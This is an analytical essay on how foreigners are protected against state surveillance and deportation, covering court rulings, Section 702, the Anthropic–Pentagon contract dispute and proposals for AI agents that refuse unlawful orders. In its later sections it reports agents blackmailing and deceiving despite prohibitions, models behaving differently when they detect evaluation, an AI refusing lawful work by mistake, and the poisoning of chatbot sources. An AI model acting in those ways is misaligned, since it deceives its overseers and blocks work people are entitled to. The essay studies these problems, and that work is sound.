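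For a foreigner, this oversight matters more than the right to sue, since people who never learn of the surveillance cannot challenge it. The BND could continue mass surveillance, as erdgeist (2020) noted in *German Federal Constitutional Court demands more oversight on BND spying*, written for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that gave evidence in the case. *Extraterritorial bulk surveillance after the German BND Act judgment* examines whether a state can respect universal human rights and still protect its own citizens. The judges thought a state could do both, but only by giving foreigners weaker protection than Germans.

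### Drone strikes through Ramstein

On 15 July 2025 the same court considered what Germany owes foreigners when an ally harms them using facilities in Germany. A 2012 drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed two relatives of the complainants, who are Yemeni, according to heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling*. Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025) explains that the American air base at Ramstein, in south-western Germany, has a relay station that sends satellite data to drones. The complainants argued that Germany had to make sure this use of the base complied with international law. A higher administrative court had agreed, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against them.

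The constitutional judges accepted that Germany has a general duty to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even for foreigners abroad. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025), someone can rely on this duty only if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law. The Yemenis lost because the lower courts' findings showed no such danger. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* adds that the judges did not decide whether Germany bore constitutional responsibility for the American operations.

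The test requires systematic violations, so a family that loses someone to a single unlawful strike cannot meet it. Still, it could help people the European Convention does not cover. In *S.S. and Others*, the case about the Libyan pullback, a judge applying the German test would have had to ask how closely Italy was connected to the operation and whether Libya systematically broke international law. The many reports of abuse in Libya would have been strong evidence that it did.

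### Where an interception takes place

An official British review estimated in 2015 that between 10 and 25 per cent of the world's international telephone and internet traffic passed through undersea cables to Britain. British intelligence agencies could therefore intercept foreigners' messages without leaving the country. *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned Joshua Wieder, an American computer specialist in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian privacy researcher in Berlin, who suspected that this had happened to them. The British tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies had held that Britain owed them no duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, because neither was in the country.

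Britain's main argument in Strasbourg was that an interference with private life happens to a person, and therefore happens where that person is. Two years earlier, the Strasbourg court had found that the same British surveillance powers breached the Convention, partly because the warrants did not need independent approval. Britain accepted that there would have been a breach in this case too if the men had been within its jurisdiction, according to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom’s bulk interception* (2023).

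Seven judges unanimously rejected Britain's argument, holding that the interference takes place where officials intercept, search, examine and use the messages. Brick Court Chambers' *UK’s secret surveillance of overseas targets within Convention jurisdiction* (2023) explains that this put the surveillance on British territory. The judges did not have to decide whether Britain had controlled either man.

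Tzanou (2023) called the ruling "laconic and largely undertheorised". If jurisdiction depends on where the officials work, the ruling might not cover British agents who tap a cable in another country. The reasoning also fits awkwardly with the cases on killing. An officer at a desk in Britain can fire a missile from a drone abroad, but under the *Banković* line of cases, jurisdiction depends on whether Britain controlled the place where the missile landed. The Convention may therefore protect a foreigner abroad better against interception of her email than against a drone strike.

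### Section 702 and the 2022 redress scheme

American law gives more weight to who the person is. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government obtain users' messages from American communications companies without an individual warrant to gather foreign intelligence. The government may target only foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States, and may not intentionally target a "US person" (mainly a citizen or permanent resident) anywhere. It has well over 200,000 targets a year.

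In 2019 an American appeals court considered the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident whose emails the government had collected while watching foreigners. The judges wrote that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, gives foreigners abroad protections that "if any, are minimal". This applied even though the interception took place in the United States, because the judges located the communication where the person under surveillance was. The European Court of Human Rights, which quotes the decision at length, rejected a similar argument from Britain in *Wieder*.

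Like the United States, Germany exempts its own citizens from this kind of targeting. The main difference is in how the two countries protect everyone else. The Kenyan journalist has a constitutional right against Germany, and parliament cannot abolish the oversight that goes with it by passing an ordinary law. Her protection against the United States comes from the purpose limits in the statute and from executive orders.

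Congress has mostly argued about Americans whose messages the programme incidentally collects. When it renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024, the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement for searching the data for Americans' messages, in a 212–212 tie. A special court approves the programme a year at a time, and surveillance can continue under existing approvals until they expire, even if the law lapses first.

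In October 2022, President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to keep electronic surveillance proportionate and to consider the privacy of all people, whatever their nationality. His order also created a way for foreigners to complain. An intelligence official examines the complaint, and a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges the Attorney General appoints from outside the government, can review that official's decision. Complainants need not show that anyone spied on them, but they are not told whether anyone did.

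The scheme is open only to people from countries the Attorney General has approved, which include the EU states, Britain and Switzerland. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. Washington needed a replacement, which gave the EU bargaining power. Kenya had no comparable leverage, so the journalist in Nairobi cannot use the new court.

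In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a first challenge to the arrangement, brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The arrangement is less secure on the American side than that ruling suggests, because a president can revoke the 2022 order without Congress's approval. In January 2025 President Trump also removed the Democratic members of the oversight board that was supposed to review the arrangement, which left the board with too few members to take formal decisions.

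### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. They later disagreed over its terms. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

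Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He said mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, but that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. His main worry was that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without human control.

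Earlier that day, when Anthropic still had until 27 February to decide, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. But he also said it would not let a company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. Neither side claimed to want the surveillance. They disagreed about whether existing law was enough to prevent it and whether a supplier could insist on a further limit.

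On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. These let the department exclude Anthropic from military contracts and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which issued opposite rulings.

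| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Whose conduct can create a supply chain risk under the statute? | An "adversary" | "Any person", even one with no hostile intent |
| Why did the department act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
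| Effect | A permanent injunction against this designation | The other designation stays in force |

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Department of War showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. The appeals court's majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

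Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published on 13 November, reports that Anthropic had challenged the ruling. Unless that challenge succeeds, the department can keep excluding Anthropic's products. Both cases concerned procurement law and the company's rights, so neither settled what the department may do to the people it monitors.

### What "domestic" leaves out

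OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February. According to published extracts, the contract allowed all lawful purposes but prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. It also listed laws and orders that the department would follow. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, objected that one of these, Executive Order 12333, lets the National Security Agency collect Americans' messages by tapping lines abroad.

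OpenAI revised the terms within days. Under the new text, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a further change to the contract. That exclusion may have helped foreigners more than the surveillance clause did, because the NSA does much of the spying on them, but the parties could agree to remove it.

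The two companies' terms treat foreigners inside the United States differently. Anthropic's phrase "domestic" surveillance would ordinarily cover an asylum seeker in Texas. OpenAI's clause does not cover her, because she is neither a US person nor a national, although American constitutional law still gives her some protection. Neither company's limit protects the journalist in Nairobi. If American law allowed it, the department could use either company's model to sort through the intercepted messages of an entire foreign city without breaching these terms.

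Amodei had a reason for limiting his rule to surveillance at home. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that democracies should use AI for their defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. A government that can watch all its own citizens can find its opponents early and make itself very hard to vote out. The US government does not gain that power over American elections by watching people in Nairobi. This is a good argument for an especially strict rule at home, and it resembles the German judges' point that a state has more power over people within its reach.

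But it does not justify having no rule abroad. The United States can also have power over foreigners, if it occupies their city, chooses its drone targets from their telephone records or gives their messages to their own police. The German judges called the same kind of exemption, for surveillance of foreigners in other countries, "alien to the Basic Law", but still let the BND do a great deal of foreign surveillance. A company could likewise permit foreign intelligence work but prohibit indiscriminate monitoring of any population and require safeguards before anyone passes the results to another government.

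### Who should decide

The department's objection is serious. Congress makes the laws on surveillance, courts interpret them and voters can remove the president who applies them, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations its product will support, soldiers depend on a company whose reasons they may not know and whose policy may change between contracts. Bellamy's complaint about judges, that people live under a power they cannot control, applies at least as well to a technology company with a veto over national defence.

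Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell something is not the same as governing. The department could still buy from OpenAI, and did. The government also has less cause to complain about a contractor that states its limits before signing than about one that stops work in the middle of an operation. This reply is convincing when the seller has competitors, but it would be much weaker if only one company could supply what the military needed, or if every supplier insisted on the same terms.

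The objection also assumes that the political process can correct a bad law. This is doubtful for mass domestic surveillance, because the government could use the surveillance against the people trying to change the law. Ely thought that judges should step in when those in power block political change. A company doesn't have that authority, but it has a good reason not to help with the surveillance.

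Foreigners abroad cannot vote to change American law, and "all lawful purposes" protects them only as far as that law does. The department's appeal to elected government therefore does not address the case of the journalist in Nairobi, yet Anthropic did not ask for a limit to protect her. Although a company that did so could not claim to be defending American voters, it could cite the Covenant, which the United States ratified in 1992 and whose Article 17 prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. The US government would probably reply, as Conrad Harper did in 1995, that the Covenant does not apply to people outside American territory.

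## AI agents that would refuse unlawful orders

Anthropic tried to limit the Department of Defense through a contract, and the department bought from a competitor. A developer or a legislature could instead build the limit into the AI, so that a system working for a ministry refuses an unlawful order as a conscientious official might. Proposals to do this concern AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and act on a computer by themselves, for example by searching files, writing to other offices or booking flights.

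A government normally needs many people to carry out a policy. To deport a planeload of foreigners, officials have to pull the files, hire the aircraft and assign the guards, and any of them can object, delay or call a journalist. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that this reliance on imperfectly loyal staff protects a country against tyranny. They fear that governments will replace such staff with "AI henchmen", which serve their principal (the person or body instructing them) and obey the law only when breaking it would harm the principal too much.

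*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) gives several reasons why AI agents would break rules more readily than people do. The agents have no moral objections of their own, are less likely to leak, and need not worry about their careers, prosecution or a travel ban. The paper cites some experimental support from studies in which machines complied much more often than humans when asked to cheat on a delegated task.

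Human refusal did little to restrain the CIA's interrogation programme, because the agency could find somebody else. Refusal by an AI model could be much more effective. If a ministry runs a thousand copies of one model that reliably refuses an order, it cannot get around the refusal by turning to another copy. But a training mistake that made the model refuse lawful orders would also stop lawful work across all thousand copies at once.

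The person harmed may also lose a legal remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight as a result. In the United States he could sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only "persons" and the state itself may be immune.

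Governments could avoid all this by not using AI agents, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that they will. Agents could make public services better and cheaper, officials may need them to supervise other AI systems, and no government will want to fall behind its rivals.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an agent should serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law on the principal's behalf. Current models can already read laws and judgments with some reliability, so a developer could train an agent to look up the relevant law, apply it, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They favor this over having programmers translate statutes into code. The law would place duties directly on the agent without giving it any rights.

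The agent would not have to follow every law. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as injuring someone. They think the case for the design is strongest where an agent exercises government power.

The harder problem is how the agent should judge what is legal. It could interpret the legal texts itself, but it might then reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule. This keeps judges in charge, but it needs safeguards so that the agent does not treat an action as lawful because it expects to hide the evidence, bribe a judge or obtain a pardon. Prediction also helps little with rules that seldom reach a court, including many rules on intelligence and war.

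Because nobody expects people to comply perfectly with the law, O'Keefe and colleagues would let an AI agent take some legal risk in doubtful cases, but they leave open how much.

A law-following agent protects people only as far as the law it follows does. From April 2024 until the repeal of the Rwanda Act, an agent that applied British statutes would have had to treat Rwanda as safe, whatever UNHCR reported. An American agent might have to accept the executive's own interpretations of the law, which in 2002 would have included Jay Bybee's definition of torture. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but don't resolve it.

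### Treaty-following AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the same idea to international agreements. A treaty-following agent carries out its principal's instructions unless they would breach one designated treaty. States remain the only parties to the treaty, and its text works as a technical limit on what their agents will do, without binding the agents as legal subjects.

With current technology, the agent could check an instruction in a written chain of reasoning before it acts:

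1. It looks for any way in which the goal, or a step towards it, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal, and ranks the interpretations.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty or the tribunal may define.
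5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another course.

The agent could interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention, which requires reading a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words, their context and its purpose. These rules leave room for partisan readings. Government lawyers often seek the most favourable interpretation they can defend, and states may want their agents to do the same. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore also consider treaties with special rules of interpretation and their own tribunal. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, giving agents precedents before anybody was harmed.

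Each state would also need to know that the others' agents follow the treaty. Inspectors might check that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, match an approved version. They might also measure a data centre's energy use to detect computation that does not appear in the agent's written reasoning. A certified server could audit a random sample of the agents' legal judgments. Maas and Olasunkanmi present these as possibilities that need more research, and consider today's agents too unreliable for the scheme.

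If an agent breached the treaty anyway, they think the state that deployed it should be responsible. They base this on the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which treat the acts of a state's organs, and of those it controls, as the state's own. The commentary to the articles says an act of state must involve some human action or omission. This requirement is usually met, because somebody at the ministry has deployed the agent and given it instructions.

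Maas and Olasunkanmi designed the scheme mainly for new treaties about AI and left existing human rights treaties to later work. Applying it to the Convention against Torture would extend it. The Convention would be an awkward text to use because its drafters wrote it for governments, it has no tribunal whose rulings bind every party, and states have attached their own conditions to it. The United States, for example, attached its "more likely than not" standard when it ratified. An American agent and a Danish one could therefore apply the same article and reach opposite results.

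### Human rights as a training signal

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests three uses of law in building AI. Legal rules can limit what a system does, legal methods of interpretation can guide its decisions in new situations, and legal institutions, such as the duties of an employee or a trustee, can serve as models for the relationship between an AI and its user. The paper treats legal compliance as a "lower bound", so a developer may require more.

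One of the choices they list, which country's law an agent follows, is especially important to non-members. The options include the law of the place where the developer, the user or the affected people are. A ministry will naturally choose its own country's law. If the law of the affected people's country also counted, a surveillance agent working in Washington might have to respect Kenyan privacy law when it monitors people in Kenya.

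In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, three Google employees, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), propose a more direct way to protect outsiders. An agent's actions can harm people who never gave it an instruction, so they want developers to use human rights law during training, when a model learns from scores that another system gives its outputs. Their scoring instructions include two ideas from human rights practice, that disadvantaged people need extra protection and that irreversible harm, such as loss of life, calls for more caution than harm that money can repair.

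They tried this on 100 simulated cases in which an agent had failed at a task. Two small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, assessed the failures twice, using a different list of principles each time. One list came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and related principles. The other, AIR 2024, combines safety rules from eight government policies and sixteen company guidelines.

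In one case, an agent missed an earlier Japanese description of a surgical suture and wrongly concluded that its user could patent the design. Under AIR 2024, the assessment treated the error as a liability problem and recommended disclaimers and a patent attorney. Under the human rights list, it considered patients who might lose affordable access to the suture and recommended options such as humanitarian licensing. The second response gives more weight to outsiders, but it is further from what the user asked for, and a wrong answer about a patent is an odd reason to discuss the right to health.

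*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) divides the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into those in Articles 3 to 21, which are mostly freedoms from interference, and those in Articles 22 to 27, which are mostly entitlements to resources. An agent can respect a freedom from interference by refusing to act, but it cannot provide anybody with medical care that way.

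### What the tests measured

The Google experiment tested how models judge an agent's mistakes, but not whether an agent would refuse orders. Other tests of the skills that refusal would require have had mixed results.

According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue a mock international court case. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, including some that were nearly perfect. They praised the organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. In a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o's decisions depended heavily on precedent and very little on whether the defendant appeared sympathetic.

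The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis got less encouraging results when they asked models to identify rules of customary international law. The models correctly explained that this requires looking at what states do and what states believe the law requires, and their answers looked plausible. Further questioning revealed that the models had reached those answers through a general literature search, which included reports by non-profit groups. An official who reads such an agent's explanation may therefore be checking a method that the agent did not use.

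Tests of whether AI models comply with human rights are at an early stage. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark based on the Universal Declaration that tested models only in English, found that the safety and fairness measures now common in audits do not track compliance with codified rights. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) lists migrants among the groups its scenarios should cover and separates failures of process from failures of outcome. That distinction is useful for deportation cases, where an official can break the rules by failing to ask a required question, even if the person comes to no harm.

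Agents have also broken explicit instructions in tests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites an Anthropic study in which capable agents resorted to blackmail and deception without being told to, and often despite direct prohibitions. Hernandez Delgado concludes that developers have no reliable way to guarantee in advance that an agent will act lawfully.

### What the companies' own rules require

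Until legislatures act, an agent's limits come mainly from documents that companies write. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes an argument similar to that of O'Keefe and colleagues. Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier or official might. It lists the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh, and asks Claude to care about people who are affected by its work but do not give it instructions. Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but for now it may not report its principals to outsiders without authorisation.

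OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, forbids the company's models from taking illegal actions. It describes human rights as paramount to OpenAI's mission and says that nobody should use the models for torture, persecution or mass surveillance.

Both documents would support refusing to help with torture. They are much less specific about deporting someone to a country that might send them on to another where they could be tortured. Anthropic said that its constitution covered its general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. A government customer would therefore need to know whether it was buying a general-access or a specialised model.

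Human rights law has influenced such documents before. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that Anthropic took some principles for an earlier version from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service.

### One seat on a removal flight

In a hypothetical case, a ministry tells its AI agent to book 60 people on a removal flight leaving on Friday. The police in the home country of one of them, Karim, tortured him, so a judge has ruled that the ministry may not send him back there. The flight goes to another country, which has agreed to take him and promised to treat him well. According to a UN report in his file, this country sent four of the last ten people in his position on to their home countries.

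A lower court has ruled that the ministry must first ask people like Karim what they fear in the transit country. The highest court has suspended that ruling until it can hear the case, as the US Supreme Court did in the *D.V.D.* litigation. For now, the ministry may fly him out without asking.

| | Agent that follows domestic law | Agent that follows the Convention against Torture | Agent trained on human rights |
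|---|---|---|---|
| What does it check? | Whether a statute, the constitution or a court order forbids the flight | Whether there are substantial grounds to fear that the flight will lead to torture | How serious and how reversible the harm to Karim could be |
| Does the high court's decision matter? | Yes, and it may settle the question | No, because the agent looks only to the treaty | It is one consideration among several. |
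| What does it probably do? | Books the seat, perhaps with a warning | Refuses the seat | Holds the seat and asks an official to look again |
| What if he faced prison for his politics at home, but not torture? | The same | Books the seat | Probably the same, with less urgency |

The first agent's answer depends on how it judges legality. If it predicts what a court would order today, it will book the flight, because the highest court has just allowed such flights. If it predicts the final judgment, its answer is much less certain, because a suspension does not decide who is right. If it relies on its own reading of the statutes, it might agree with the lower court and refuse.

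The second agent refuses because the Committee against Torture reads Article 3 of the Convention against Torture as covering chain refoulement, which is removal to a state that would send the person on to a country where they risk torture. The Committee's reading does not bind states. The risk in the file is about 40 per cent, which is below the American standard of "more likely than not", so an agent applying that standard would book the seat.

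The third agent's behaviour is the hardest to predict. Karim is vulnerable and torture is irreversible, so its training points towards caution. But the Universal Declaration, which bans torture and recognises a right to seek asylum, has no rule on return. The agent might also hold the seat of a passenger whose daughter is about to sit her school exams, which neither of the other agents would do. And if it has learned to weigh the severity of harms, a minister who describes a grave enough emergency might persuade it to book Karim after all, although no emergency is supposed to override an absolute right. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues recognise part of the problem and want rules that refer the agent to case law when rights conflict, rather than leaving it to balance them itself.

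Refusing to book Karim's seat is only one possible response. It keeps the agent from taking part in the wrong, but an official can then book the seat by hand, which might take five minutes, so Karim may still end up on the plane.

If the agent *asks for review*, it puts Karim's seat on hold and sends the file to a person who can decide. The review helps a great deal if that person is an independent lawyer with time to read the UN report, but very little if it is the official who ordered the flight. The seat should stay on hold until somebody answers, because a review that finishes after Friday would come too late to help Karim.

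If the agent *reports* an unlawful order, it tells somebody outside the ministry, such as a judge or the lawyer of the man affected. This would probably help him most, since a lawyer could ask a court for an urgent order. It is also the most dangerous power to give an agent, because one that has misread the law or been deceived by a forged document could send confidential files to the wrong people. A legislature could reduce the danger by choosing the recipient itself, for instance by requiring a copy of every refusal to go automatically to an inspector with security clearance. Alberto Mora's threat of a memorandum was enough to move Donald Rumsfeld, so ministry officials who know in advance that they cannot prevent a record might change what they ask for.

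### Disputed law and mistaken refusals

The most common objection is that law is too uncertain for a machine to enforce. The rules on returning people to other countries support this. Judges disagree about how great a risk must be to bar a return, and on a single day in November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights changed what states must check at the Belarus border. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law is sometimes indeterminate, but much of it is clear. An order to waterboard a prisoner, or to fly a man directly to a country to which a judge has forbidden his return, raises no difficult legal question. An agent could refuse such orders and send disputed ones for review.

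Even an accurate agent would often be wrong when it refused. Suppose a ministry schedules 10,000 removals a year, of which 100 are unlawful, and the agent judges 95 per cent of both kinds correctly. It will stop 95 of the unlawful removals and let five through. It will also stop 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones, so about five in six of its refusals will be mistakes.

These numbers are a good reason for a ministry not to let the agent make the final decision, and a fairly good argument for having a lawyer review the files it flags. The lawyer would have to read 590 files instead of 10,000, and most mistakes would cause a few days' delay, whereas a missed case could end in torture. The arrangement will fail if the lawyer gets used to false alarms and starts approving files without reading them.

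Somebody may also tamper with the sources an agent consults. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence the answers of AI models. In tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. A government could plant favourable accounts of a transit country in the same way. Restricting the agent to authenticated documents would help, but somebody would have to choose them, and an official list might leave out those from UNHCR.

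### Harmless steps and literal obedience

A ministry could divide the work among several agents, with one compiling a list of names, another buying 60 seats and a third writing to the transit country. None of these acts is unlawful by itself. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent may recognise that the combined result is illegal and still treat its own part as lawful, because the illegality comes from what another agent does.

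An AI agent that books removals could refuse to book anyone unless the file showed that an official had asked the person what he feared and had considered where the receiving country might send him. This would be a better safeguard than giving one agent the whole case and the power to stop the others, because that agent could not react to a protection order that nobody had shown it. Officials could still lie to the booking agent, but they would have to falsify a record to do so.

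Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that optimises for the exact wording of a law will look for the nearest action the wording does not forbid. If the rule is "do not send Karim home", a flight to the transit country is such an action. To see why that is wrong, the agent has to understand what the rule is for, and she argues that this requires the moral judgment that law-following was meant to replace. She goes too far, at least for this rule. Courts and UN bodies have already spelled out that the ban on return covers indirect routes, so an agent can learn that from legal sources. Her argument is stronger for evasions that no court has considered.

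She also fears "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while it is being tested and stops when supervision weakens. Experiments have shown that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. She recommends tests designed to expose such differences and continued monitoring after deployment. Ideally, somebody outside the ministry would monitor a ministry's agent.

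### Whose reading of the law counts

In Karim's case the highest court has let the flights continue. If an agent stops one because of how a company trained it, unelected engineers seem to have overruled the judges. Waldron objects to letting a few judges override a legislature, and he would have more reason to object to giving that power to a few employees in California.

The answer to the objection depends on the agent's design. An agent that follows domestic law by predicting court decisions leaves the courts in charge. A treaty-following agent enforces a promise that the state made, and the parties can choose who interprets it. Human rights training is the most exposed to the objection, because the developer chooses the principles and how much each one counts. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues want human rights lawyers and civil society groups to take part in that work, which would improve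 it but not make it democratic.

The court has allowed the ministry to fly Karim out but has not ordered it to. A human clerk who refused to book the ticket would therefore not be defying the judges, though she might lose her job, and the ministry could ask somebody else. The same is true of an agent as long as the ministry still has people who can book a flight. If it has dismissed them all, the agent can block the removal by refusing.

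Courts could gain too much power over agents. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that one trial judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country overnight, even if the judge is wrong. They suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges should hear such cases first.

### Governments that prefer obedience

A government that wants to break the law can buy or train a model that will help. The US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic partly because it feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations, and other suppliers will have noticed. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI "henchmen", systems that would carry out unlawful orders, unless the law prevents it.

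O'Keefe and colleagues propose that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a sensitive government role should first have to show that it follows the law. Courts could set aside official decisions made by unapproved agents. Approved agents could refuse to deal with unapproved ones, and the chips in government data centres could block them from running. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that such requirements might slow the government's adoption of AI, but think careful drafting can limit the delay.

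These measures would work best against a rogue official or agency in a state whose courts and parliament still function. They offer much less protection when the majority wants the policy, because a parliament that requires agents to follow the law can also change that law. The Rwanda Act, for example, changed British law and did not order anybody to break it.

A treaty could hold a government to its promise even then, because a new statute would not change the text its agents follow. But Maas and Olasunkanmi's scheme relies on states wanting to check on each other. They have an obvious reason to do so with cyberattacks or military AI, where one side's cheating endangers the other. Denmark has little to gain from inspecting the software another country uses to book deportation flights, and Karim, who has a great deal to gain, is not a party to the treaty.
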